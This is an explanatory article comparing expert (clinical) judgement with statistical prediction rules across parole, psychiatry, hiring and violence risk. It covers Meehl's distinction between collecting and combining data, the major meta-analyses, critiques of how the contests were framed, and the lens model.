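# Clinical versus statistical prediction, and what experts add when they know something the model does not

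## What is being compared, and what counts as private information?

Clinical and statistical prediction are two ways of forecasting an uncertain outcome, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, a patient will recover or a student will pass. In clinical prediction a person weighs the evidence informally, whereas in statistical prediction a fixed rule computes the forecast from data. The word "clinical" comes from psychiatry and psychology, but it also covers judgements by parole boards, loan officers and admissions committees. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s, and the rules have usually matched or beaten the experts. The main qualification is that an expert who knows something about a case that the rule leaves out may be able to improve the rule's forecast, even if the expert is the worse forecaster overall. Courts, hospitals and firms now face the choice between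 expert and rule with AI systems as well as simple formulas.

Pennsylvania's parole decisions in the late 1970s show both methods applied to the same people. Prison staff wrote a summary of each case, an analyst reviewed it, and an interviewer then read the reports, met the prisoner and made a recommendation. Interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners between October 1977 and May 1978. The parole board reached a final decision on 743 of them and granted parole to 84.7% of those. It followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case. The interviewers also rated each prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. Within a year, about a quarter of the parolees had failed by the board's standards, for instance by absconding, committing a crime or breaking a condition of parole.

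*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how other researchers checked the ratings against these failures. No rating correlated with failure above .06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A rule that used three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions, and the number of prison rules broken in the last year inside) reached .22. The interviewers had background facts of this sort too. They were better at predicting how serious any new crime would be. Their ratings of assault potential correlated .27 with that outcome, but past heroin use alone, recorded as yes or no, correlated .45.

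Neither method did well, but the follow-up slightly understated the interviewers' accuracy. It could include only prisoners whom the board had released, which excluded most of those with the worst ratings and so lowered the correlation. Because the board released 85% of the prisoners, correcting for this would raise the .06 correlation only a little.

### Collecting data and combining them

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the two methods their standard definitions in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method assigns a person to a class based on facts about them, then looks up how often each outcome has occurred in that class. The clinician instead forms a hypothesis about the individual, perhaps in a case conference, and predicts from that. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,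 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, widened the statistical method to include any procedure that always gives the same prediction from the same data.

That definition covers both some very crude rules and learned models. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees that counted how many of 21 factors favored or weighed against each parolee's success. The Pennsylvania parole board later used a random forest, a model that pools the predictions of many decision trees, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). Older writers call all of these methods "actuarial" or "mechanical". Researchers on hiring and admissions tend to contrast "mechanical" with "holistic", as in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* by Meijer, Neumann and colleagues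 (2020), among others.

All these definitions concern only how someone or something turns facts into a forecast, not how the facts were gathered. Grove and Lloyd (2006), in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, call this separation of gathering from combining Meehl's crucial distinction. People often mistake "statistical prediction beats clinical prediction" for "tests beat interviews". But a formula can take an interviewer's impressions as inputs, and a psychologist can base a judgment on a machine-scored test.

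Jack Sawyer's 1966 review of 45 studies, *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*, set out the distinction in a table whose core has four cells. The names in quotation marks are Sawyer's, and the examples come from a study of cancer and one of psychiatric diagnosis.

| | A person combines the data | A rule combines the data |
|---|---|---|
| **People collect the data** | Pathologists look at a biopsy slide and give one overall rating of how severe the disease is ("pure clinical") | Pathologists rate the slide on nine features, and a formula turns the nine ratings into a prediction of survival time ("trait ratings") |
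| **A test or record supplies the data** | A psychologist reads a patient's scores on a standard personality questionnaire and judges whether the patient is neurotic or psychotic ("profile interpretation") | A simple sum of some of the same scores, minus others, sorts the patient into one group or the other ("pure statistical") |

Entries in the same row differ only in the method of combining information, which is the comparison Meehl cared about. The top row isolates this difference well because the same pathologists looked at the same slides.

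Sawyer added rows for mixtures. In some, the data come from both sources, as they did for the Pennsylvania interviewers, who had a file and a conversation. In others, an expert sees the rule's prediction before deciding, or a rule uses the expert's prediction as an input.

Real comparisons often change both the data and the method. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's description of a typical one, in which Theodore Sarbin compared forecasts of the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had those two numbers plus an interviewer's notes, an inventory of vocational interests, a personality test, further aptitude and achievement tests, and an eight-page form about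 the student's life. They then met the student. If the counsellors' forecasts had been more accurate, nobody could have told whether they were better at combining evidence or just had more of it.

Meehl's first ground rule was that both methods should work from the same data. Researchers have often broken it, nearly always in the experts' favour. In most of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the experts had all the statistical rule's data and more, and in none did the rule have more than the experts. Better data therefore can't explain the rule's success when it predicts more accurately than the experts. But when the experts do better after seeing more data, as Dawes and colleagues point out, we don't know how well the rule would have done with the same information.

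### What the model has and what the expert has

A little notation keeps the two sources of advantage apart. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write Y for the outcome, such as rearrest, and X for the recorded inputs, such as age, charges and criminal history. U stands for whatever the expert can take into account that the data do not capture; their examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. The last ingredient is noise, meaning influences on the expert's judgement that have little or nothing to do with the outcome, such as fatigue. Then:

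Model's prediction = f(X)

Expert's prediction = g(X, U, noise)

Here f is the statistical model's method of turning information into a forecast, and g is the expert's. If an expert has all of the information in X but ignores half of it, that is part of g.

U counts as private information only if it helps predict the outcome, so that people with the same X but different U turn out differently on average. A gang tattoo may add nothing if the person's file already lists gang offences. Experts can't tell whether a cue is predictive from how informative it feels. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class remorse as U and demeanour as noise, but a judge reads remorse largely from demeanour, and we can tell which of the two the judge was picking up only by looking at outcomes.

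A fixed rule returns the same number whenever it is given the same file, so its predictions have no noise, unlike an expert's. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement*, a paper on medical school admissions, describes mechanical methods as perfectly reproducible and clinical ones as containing error that comes from the rater. Reproducible predictions can still be wrong, since a bad rule makes the same mistakes each time.

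What counts as U also depends on the model. If an interviewer's impression of remorse is recorded as a score from 1 to 5 and the formula uses that score, it is part of X, even though a person collected it.

### Why information is private

Sometimes a model leaves out a fact because it is rare. In Meehl's classic broken-leg case, a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema has no term for a freshly broken leg. Even if the fracture is in the person's file, nobody can estimate how much it should count from past data in which almost no one had one.

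Other facts are common but were never recorded, such as the tattoo and much of what a doctor learns at the bedside. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive-care patients, predicted less well than a specialist who had taken the patient's history, examined the patient and reviewed the laboratory results. They suspect that the examination revealed valid predictors that the score lacked. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than such specialist judgements at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

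Designers leave some facts out of a model on purpose, for legal or privacy reasons. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, criminal risk tools do not use race, gender or sexual orientation as predictors. Leaving out gender can make a tool less accurate, because a tool that treats women like men may overstate the risk that women will reoffend. A judge who knows that the defendant is a woman then has private information in the full sense, whether or not the judge may legally act on it. Leaving out race does not remove all information about it, because the tools use age, and Black defendants in US data are younger on average than white ones.

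Experts may also perceive things they cannot easily put into words. A pathologist may notice something about a slide that none of the nine rated features captures. Dawes and colleagues are unsure whether to call such an overall impression an input, which a formula could in principle use, or an act of combining that the pathologist has already performed. They note that nearly every input to a statistical model began with a person perceiving and coding something, which makes it hard to separate collecting information from combining it here. Under either description, if the impression predicts survival among patients with identical ratings, it is private information relative to a formula that has only the ratings.

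News is private because of its timing. A risk score computed in March cannot reflect a job offer that falls through in April. The lost job is not rare, secret or hard to describe, so the expert's advantage lasts only until somebody updates the file. Events that come after both forecasts help neither the expert nor the model. Dawes and colleagues give the example of the old friends a parolee happens to meet in the first few days out of jail. Those meetings may matter a great deal, but no interviewer or formula could have used them.

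### Measuring accuracy

Four measures recur in this literature, and they do not always agree.

The hit rate is the share of predictions that turn out right. It is simple but easily misleads. About a quarter of the Pennsylvania parolees failed, so anyone who predicted success for all of them would have been right about 75% of the time without helping the board tell which ones were more likely to fail.

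Correlation measures how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. The three-fact rule, with a correlation of .22, accounts for about 5% of the variation, and the interviewers' predictions, with a correlation of .06, account for less than half of 1%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial risk tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

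Mean squared error is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. For probabilities of yes-or-no events, it is called the Brier score. A forecaster who gave every Pennsylvania parolee a 25% chance of failing would have scored about 0.19.

Halving every probability a model produces doesn't change its AUC or its correlation, because the ranking and relative spacing stay the same, but it does change its mean squared error. An expert who ranks cases well but exaggerates the danger can therefore beat a model on AUC and lose to it on mean squared error.

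### Three different questions

Much of the disagreement about experts and models comes from using evidence on one question to answer another. Most of the older studies tested whether the expert or the model is more accurate alone. They compared the error of the model's prediction, f(X), with the error of the expert's, g(X, U, noise). The Pennsylvania figures are evidence only about this comparison.

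Whether the expert adds anything to the model is a separate question. One can test this by taking cases to which the model gives the same score and checking whether the expert's judgement still separates those that turn out well from those that turn out badly. An expert with a poor overall record might pass, since noise in their judgements can outweigh the contribution of U without eliminating it. Passing does not prove that the expert has private information, because the model may be making poor use of X. In that case, a better model trained on the same data would remove the expert's contribution, which it could not do if the contribution came from U.

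A third question is whether the expert's final decisions improve when the expert sees the model's prediction. The answer depends as much on how experts respond to the prediction as on the information available to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that a highly accurate recommendation may have little effect if judges routinely disregard it. Judges also consider things other than risk, such as deterrence and retribution, so a judge who departs from a tool's recommendation may still accept its forecast.

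A claim of improvement also needs a baseline. Experts who see a model's predictions may do better than they would unaided but still do worse than the model alone. Complementarity is a harder standard, which requires expert and model together to beat either one alone. A trial that compares only aided with unaided experts cannot show whether they have met it.

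## How often do statistical rules beat experts who see the same data?

Studies comparing experts with statistical rules have given fairly consistent results for almost a century. The rule does noticeably better in about half of them, the two do about equally well in most of the rest, and the expert is rarely clearly better. But few studies gave the expert and the rule exactly the same data, and many of the older studies on crime and violence had serious flaws.

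### The early contests

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of is Burgess's 1928 study of Illinois parolees, which included both a tally of 21 factors and the predictions of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had access to all 21 factors. They were slightly more accurate than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of the cases undecided, while the tally produced a forecast for everyone.

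Those undecided cases make the comparison hard to interpret. The psychiatrists could skip difficult cases, which may explain their small lead on successes. The tally may also have had a small advantage. Accounts differ on whether expert opinion or the violation rates of these same parolees determined which way each factor counted. If the violation rates did, the tally was tuned to the cases it was then tested on, but with 3,000 cases and no fitted weights, that can't have helped it much.

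Sarbin's contest at Minnesota compared counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used two numbers. The counsellors had more information, but they did no better than the equation for women and worse for men. A later review by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, lists the correlations with actual grades. For the 89 women, the correlation was .70 for the equation and .69 for the counsellors. For the 73 men, the figures were .45 and .35, so the equation accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and the counsellors for about 12%.

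The widest gap among these early studies appeared in a psychiatric hospital. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the duration of the psychosis to whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman set the weights by judgement, guided by earlier studies. Before treatment began, the psychiatric staff met to discuss each patient and made their own forecast, using the same five outcome levels, from "unimproved" to "remission". Over all 343 patients, the scale was correct for about 81% and the staff for about 45%, calculated from the percentages that Grove and Meehl report.

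The staff probably had some help, too, because a staff meeting also judged how well the treatment had worked, and people who remember their own forecasts may lean towards confirming them. Many of the scale's items were the vague impressions that psychiatrists form in their ordinary work, so its advantage came from adding them up rather than from having harder facts.

When Meehl reviewed the field in 1954, there were about 20 studies comparing clinicians with statistical rules. He scored only one for the clinicians, a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, but its test statistics were later found to have been inflated, and the result was actually a tie. By 1957 Meehl had counted 27 studies, of which 17 favoured the statistical method, 10 were about even and none favoured the clinician. Meehl's 1954 book had alarmed many clinicians, and some ran their own studies in response, but these didn't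 change the pattern much. According to Grove and Meehl, about three-fifths of the studies from the following decades favoured the rule and about two-fifths were ties.

### The 136 studies

Tallies like these depend on what counts as a tie. In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that set an explicit threshold for ties. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that used both human judgment and statistical rules to predict human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of each. They found 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons. The outcomes included medical diagnoses, success in training, parole violations and company bankruptcies. The judges ranged from novices to medical specialists with many years of experience, and the rules from a cut-off on a single variable to the artificial intelligence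 of the day.

The reviewers excluded studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, because one method might have had easier cases. For the same reason, they excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the rule had to cover everyone, as in Burgess's study.

Some studies reported hit rates and others correlations, so Grove and colleagues converted each hit rate p to arcsin(√p) and each correlation r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] to put them on a common scale. For every pair of predictions in a study, they subtracted the clinicians' value from the rule's, and they took the median difference as that study's result. They counted a difference of at least 0.1 as a win for the more accurate method and anything smaller as a tie.

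By this standard, a rule wins if it is right 60% of the time and the clinician is right 50% of the time, since arcsin(√0.60) is 0.886 and arcsin(√0.50) is 0.785. A correlation of .57 for the rule against .50 for the clinician is also enough. When both are very accurate, a difference of 0.1 represents fewer percentage points, so a rule that is right about 87% of the time beats a clinician who is right 80% of the time. A win in this study therefore means a difference that might matter in practice, but not necessarily a large one.

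By this standard, 63 studies favoured the rule, 65 were ties and 8 favoured the clinician. (Grove and Meehl had reported the split as 64, 64 and 8 in 1996, before the full analysis appeared.) If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would almost never split the 71 decided studies 63 to 8. The rule's average advantage was still small, about 10% according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a guide for forensic psychologists.

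Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which clinicians predicted better than the rules, but they found none. The eight exceptions came from different areas and professions and had nothing obvious in common. Clinicians with more experience or longer training did not do noticeably better against the rules. The type of rule mattered somewhat. Weighted sums of the predictors did best, and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well.

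Rules that let one factor change the importance of another also had an apparent advantage, but almost all of it came from one study of a personality questionnaire, in which Lewis Goldberg compared a very large number of formulas with novice and expert judges. Without that study, the difference fell to about two percentage points in the hit rate.

### Studies in which the clinicians had more data

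Experts and statistical rules did not always have exactly the same data in these studies. Grove and colleagues included a study if both methods had the same information, or if one method's information was a subset of the other's. For example, they included a study if the clinician had facts x, y, z and w and the rule had only x and y, but excluded it if the clinician had x and y and the rule had y and z.

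When one side had more information, it was always the clinicians, so many of them had information that the statistical rule lacked. The studies show that this extra information seldom made clinicians more accurate than the rule, but they do not show whether the clinicians' forecasts could have improved the rule's. The inclusion criteria also excluded cases in which each side had information the other lacked, which is common when a model searches thousands of records and an expert talks to the person.

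Grove and Meehl attribute the eight wins for clinicians to a mixture of chance and the additional data that clinicians had. They think this data probably also helped clinicians match the rules in many of the ties. If so, some of the information that the rules in those studies lacked had predictive value.

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against the rules when interview material was among the predictors, even though an interviewer can ask about whatever the file leaves out. One possible reason, which Kuncel and colleagues suggest from research on hiring, is that assessors may give too much weight to parts of a candidate's personality or demeanour that are unrelated to later performance. If so, an interview would add some private information but more noise. The evidence on interviews is indirect, because it comes from comparing studies that had interviews with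 studies that did not, and these may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show whether the problem was the interview itself or how clinicians used it.

A second large meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, focused on mental health practitioners. It used 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall. In the most rigorous group of studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, they were 13% more accurate. For predictions of violence or crime, the figure was 17%, according to Palo Alto University. The gap also varied with the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available to the clinicians and the formulas, so no single percentage applies to every kind of prediction.

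Medical diagnosis fits the general pattern less well. Only a few studies have directly compared doctors with the short scoring rules that hospitals use to rule a disease in or out, and the rules have rarely been better. Often one misses fewer cases of the disease while the other sends fewer healthy people for tests. This can happen when the doctor and the rule are equally good at telling ill patients from healthy ones but use different cutoffs for "probably ill".

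### Hiring and admissions

Employers and universities usually collect a good deal of information about applicants and then leave it to somebody, or to a meeting, to form an overall view. Kuncel and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy this last step costs. They found 17 studies, with 25 samples, in which experts and a rule had both predicted how the same kind of applicant would turn out. Where a study offered several comparisons, they chose the one in which the two sides' information matched most closely. They never allowed the rule to use something that the experts could not see, although in many cases the experts had more. The average correlations with the outcomes were:

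| Outcome | Rule | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results, such as finishing the degree | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the rule's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts'. The rule explains about 19% of the variation in performance, compared with about 8% for the experts. A good selection system raises the share of new staff who turn out to be satisfactory. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who accepts 30% of applicants loses about a quarter of that gain if experts, rather than a rule, combine the information about each applicant.

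These figures may overstate the rules' accuracy. Many of the rules were regressions that researchers tested on the same people they had used to set the weights. With a small sample, a regression picks up coincidences that will not recur. In one sample of 35 employees, predictions from a regression on interviews, tests, exercises and biographical data correlated .78 with job performance, compared with .35 for the assessors' predictions. The regression's correlation would probably be lower in a new sample. Kuncel and colleagues applied two corrections for this problem. Under the stricter one, the rules lost their advantage on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better than the rules on any.

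Eight of the 25 comparisons are better evidence against this worry, because the rule gave every component equal weight and so had no weights to fit to chance. It beat the experts in all eight, by between .07 and .17.

The experts had the higher correlation, before any correction, in only one of the 25 comparisons. That comparison came from a 1964 study of 38 students, in which the correlation was .74 for faculty ratings and .54 for the formula. The faculty had one kind of achievement score that the formula did not use, which may explain the result, but chance could also produce a gap this large in such a small sample.

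These experts knew the jobs and organisations they were selecting for and had extensive information about the applicants, so it would be hard to call them unqualified. The averages may even understate the gap, because Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for errors in measuring performance, or for the fact that employers and universities see the performance of only the people they accept.

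### Crime and violence

Violence prediction was long the field with the most confident claims and some of the weakest evidence. In 1974 Ennis and Litwack compared psychiatric predictions of dangerousness to flipping coins in the courtroom. In 1981 John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated that clinicians who predicted violence were right at most a third of the time. The American Psychiatric Association cited this research to the US Supreme Court in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), arguing that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness, but the Court rejected the argument.

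Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, found nine systematic reviews that favoured structured methods over unstructured judgement, and traced the 46 original studies of unstructured judgement that those reviews relied on. Two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had flaws serious enough to create a high risk of bias. None of the nine reviews had directly compared modern risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement.

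One especially damaging flaw is that many of the studies never recorded anybody's prediction. They treated an administrative decision, such as whether to release a patient, as a forecast. But a hospital may keep a patient because it considers a 20% chance of violence too high. If the patient then harms nobody, a study of this kind would wrongly count the hospital's decision as a failed prediction. In 1994, Douglas Mossman reanalysed the earlier research using methods that separate how well clinicians rank patients by risk from the level of risk at which they act. He found that clinicians had "a modest, better-than-chance level of accuracy", but that statistical methods still did better.

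So there was good reason to doubt how badly clinicians predicted, but less to doubt that statistical rules did better. Some legal scholars doubted that too. Sonja Starr argued in 2014 that most studies in the general literature concerned matters such as medical diagnosis and business failure, and that there was no persuasive evidence that risk tools predict reoffending better than judges do.

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, which provides much stronger evidence than the earlier reviews. They registered their plan in advance, which limits the freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, and included only studies that had compared a tool directly with unstructured judgement. Only 31 studies qualified, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 risk judgements. The tools' total scores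 predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than the unstructured judgements did. The result held after they allowed for the risk of bias in the studies, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring reoffending.

The advantage of statistical rules can be reliable but small. In 2011 the American Psychological Association told a court that structured tools offer "a modest advantage over unstructured approaches". In a 2012 meta-analysis of 24,827 people by Fazel and colleagues, cited by Palo Alto University, only 41% of those whom violence-prediction tools classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offence. The tools were right much more often about the people they classed as low risk, about 91% of whom did not commit one.

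Some structured tools are not statistical rules, because the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then decides the overall level of risk without a formula. This method is called structured professional judgement. The same 2012 meta-analysis found no significant difference in accuracy between these tools and the ones that compute a score. Laura Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies likewise found the assessors' final ratings about as accurate as statistical instruments. If that is right, much of the weakness of unaided judgement in this field may come from which facts people consider, and a checklist would correct a good part of it.

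Pooled results like this call for some caution, however, because they mix tools that different researchers tested on different people. The researchers' own interests matter too. Palo Alto University describes another analysis in which studies by a tool's designers reported predictive accuracy about twice as high as independent studies did.

### Were the contests fair?

The psychologist Robert Holt, a long-standing critic of Meehl's conclusion, objected that the studies were unfair to clinicians. Researchers often asked them to forecast things outside their normal work, such as college grades, and gave them little chance to study what success in the task required. The formula came from past data on exactly that outcome. On Holt's view, clinicians might have done as well as the formula if they had made the same preparations.

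Sarbin's counsellors could perhaps object that the task was unfamiliar, although advising students was their job. Wittman's psychiatrists were forecasting how their own hospital's patients would respond to their own treatment, yet they lost by more than the counsellors did. The assessors in Kuncel and colleagues' studies also knew the jobs in question. In most of the 136 studies, clinicians had extra information, which gave them an advantage. If unfamiliarity with the task were the main problem, more experienced clinicians should have come closer to the rules or beaten them, but Grove and Meehl found almost no sign of that.

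Holt's objection is stronger on learning from results. A formula's designer knows how thousands of past cases ended, whereas a clinician may rarely hear what became of a patient or a parolee. Two experiments that Viljoen and colleagues describe in their 2021 review suggest that such feedback matters. In 2018, Dressel and Farid gave short descriptions of real defendants to untrained people recruited online, who predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But these participants learned after each of their 50 predictions whether it had been right, which practising clinicians almost never do. In a new study by Lin and colleagues in 2020, participants who received no such feedback did significantly worse than the risk tools.

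## Why do rules win when the data are shared?

If an expert and a rule have the same facts about each case, and we judge both by their average accuracy, no expert, however skilled, can expect to beat the best possible rule. But experts often lose even to crude rules, such as a tally of parole factors, because of how they combine facts, and especially because they treat similar cases so differently.

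### The best prediction for identical cases

Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and that 70 of them will recover. A rule that predicts recovery for everyone is right 70 times. An expert who knows about the 70% might try to do better by picking out the 30 exceptions. But nothing in the records distinguishes those 30, so the expert is in effect choosing at random. Of the 70 patients the expert expects to recover, about 49 will. Of the 30 the expert expects not to recover, about 9 won't. The expert is therefore right about 58 times, 12 fewer than the rule.

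Probabilities work the same way. If 70% of patients have the outcome, a forecast of 70% for every patient has a mean squared error of 0.21. If the expert instead says 50% for a random half of the patients and 90% for the rest, the forecasts still average 70%, but the error rises to 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the variance of the expert's forecasts, which is all noise because the split is random.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the general version of this argument, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work on decision theory in the 1940s. Sort everyone into groups with the same recorded inputs, X. Within a group, let q be the share of people for whom the outcome occurs. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for forecasting p when the outcome occurs, and S(p, 0) the penalty when it doesn't. If everyone in the group gets the same forecast, the group's average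 penalty is:

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The penalty for the whole population is the average of these group penalties, weighted by group size. So the best method picks the best p for each group separately, and that p depends only on q and the penalty. For mean squared error, the best p is q. Giving different forecasts to people in the same group would help only if the differences tracked the outcome, and nothing in X could make them do so.

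Recht's conclusion that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition" is true of the best rule, which can be known for certain only after seeing all the outcomes. A real rule has to estimate q from past cases, and there may be too few of them. As Grove and Meehl point out, ten yes-or-no facts already divide people into 1,024 groups. Designers usually get round this by assuming a simple structure, for instance that the factors add up, but the assumption may be wrong. Recht also warns that a rule can have too few predictors, too many, or useless ones, and that missing data is a common problem in predictions about people. An expert could in principle give every group the right forecast and tie with the best rule. Only the actual comparisons show that simple rules usually come close enough to the best one to match or beat the experts.

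### Recht's complaint about the terms of the contest

The argument depends on several conditions. The question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether or not a parolee reoffends within a year, while Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. The data must also be machine-readable. This excluded a great deal in 1954, and in 1986 Meehl noted that computers could still barely recognise printed characters. Language models can now process the notes in a patient's health record, so this condition excludes much less.

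The future must also resemble the past. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because they become outdated, whereas hospitals may leave a risk score unchanged for decades. Grove and Meehl argue that a changing world will mislead clinicians too, since their sense of what matters also comes from past cases. Rules are also easy to update. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1980 analysis in which Rubin examined how 82 law schools could predict their students' performance from college grades and an aptitude test. Rubin took the weights that suited each school and moved them part of the way towards the average for all schools. The adjusted weights generally predicted new results better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the overall average. So a changing world is mainly a reason to keep a rule up to date, though this doesn't help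 patients whose hospitals haven't done so.

Finally, the contest must be judged by average scores on a measure agreed in advance. Recht objects most to this condition. Once both sides accept it, the best procedure follows mechanically, which Recht calls "metrical determinism". On this view the contest is rigged, because people first arranged the problem to suit a machine and then found that a machine could solve it. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that the measure leaves out, and the people whose cases they decide care more about their own case than about the average.

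The psychologist Gordon Allport had made a related objection in 1942. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. That person either will or won't, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of argument in 1952, saying that if every patient were unique in the way critics of statistics claimed, doctors couldn't learn from their earlier patients either.

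Grove and Meehl argue that averages matter even to someone who will face a choice only once. If a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette and offers a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding five bullets and the other holding one, the choice matters even though the prisoner will pull the trigger only once. In the same way, a patient considering an operation wants to know how often it succeeds and how often it kills, and would be right to distrust a surgeon who refused to discuss the statistics.

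This is a good answer to Allport, and it gives the people affected by a decision a reason to want the more accurate method. It is a weaker answer to Recht's point about what the measure leaves out, because a rule that predicts rearrest better than a judge may not balance safety against mercy better. But that point doesn't explain why the experts lost. In the studies, they were trying to predict the same outcomes as the rules, and many of them had additional information. Under the agreed terms, an expert can't beat the best rule but could still tie with it.

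### Dividing a judgement into parts

Psychologists use the lens model to find out where an expert's accuracy is lost. It treats the recorded inputs, or cues, as a lens through which the expert sees the outcome. Hammond, Hursch and Todd published the basic equation in 1964, and Tucker put it into the form that researchers now use:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcomes. To get the other terms, a researcher fits two weighted sums of the same cues, one to predict the outcomes and the other to predict the expert's judgements.

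The values below come from *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), which reanalysed judgements that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Clinicians believed that diagnosis depended on the pattern among the scores, so adding up the scores should have done badly on this task.

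| Term | Meaning | Average psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| Rₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome | .46 |
| Rₛ | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the expert's own judgements | .77 |
| G | How closely the two weighted sums agree, which depends on whether the expert gives the cues suitable weights | .68 |
| C | Whether the parts of the judgements and outcomes that the weighted sums miss are related to each other | .08 |

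The first term of the equation, .68 × .46 × .77, or about .24, is the accuracy that comes from adding up the cues. It cannot exceed Rₑ, and it falls below Rₑ when the expert uses poor weights (a low G) or departs from them (a low Rₛ).

The second part is accuracy that a linear model can't capture. An expert might know, for example, that a high score on one scale is alarming only when another score is low. Any private information the expert had would also count here, but these psychologists saw only the 11 scores. This part adds about .05, for a total of .29. The psychologists' average was .28, and the small difference comes from rounding and averaging.

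Dawes and colleagues say studies consistently find that this second part of judgement is unrelated to accuracy. Goldberg's figures are slightly more favourable to the experts. C was positive in six of the seven patient groups, and in one group of 181 it accounted for about half of the psychologists' modest accuracy.

Rₛ is an imperfect measure of noise. It falls when an expert gives different answers to the same case, but also when an expert consistently follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum. Removing an expert's departures from a weighted sum should make the predictions worse if the departures are valid, and better if they are mostly noise. Goldberg tested which happened.

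### Replacing judges with models of themselves

A psychologist at a suicide prevention centre has to judge from a telephone call whether the caller is likely to attempt suicide. The centre has no reliable record of what happened to earlier callers, so nobody can fit a formula to the outcomes. Goldberg began by asking whether anything could still improve the psychologist's predictions.

Goldberg suggested fitting a formula to the psychologist's judgements. A researcher records the cues in a set of cases and the psychologist's judgement of each case, then finds the weights that best reproduce those judgements. The resulting formula makes all later predictions. It is fitted without any data on outcomes, so it draws only on the psychologist's judgements, but its predictions are free of the psychologist's noise. Dawes later noted that in 1923 Henry Wallace, a future US vice-president, had proposed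 a similar analysis of how judges rated corn.

Replacing a psychologist with a model of their judgements sets Rₛ to 1 in the lens model equation. The second half of the equation then disappears, and the model's accuracy is G × Rₑ. With Goldberg's averages, perfect consistency raises accuracy by about .07, while losing whatever the psychologist knew beyond the weighted sum lowers it by about .05. The net gain is small, with the average correlation with the diagnoses rising from .28 for the psychologists' judgements to .31 for their models' predictions.

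The gain was small, but it held for almost every psychologist. The model was more accurate than the person for 25 of the 29 psychologists, and the difference was tiny for the other four. Among the 200 patients whom the psychologists judged most accurately, all 29 models were more accurate than their psychologists. When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the other nine-tenths, 72% of the models still did better than their psychologists.

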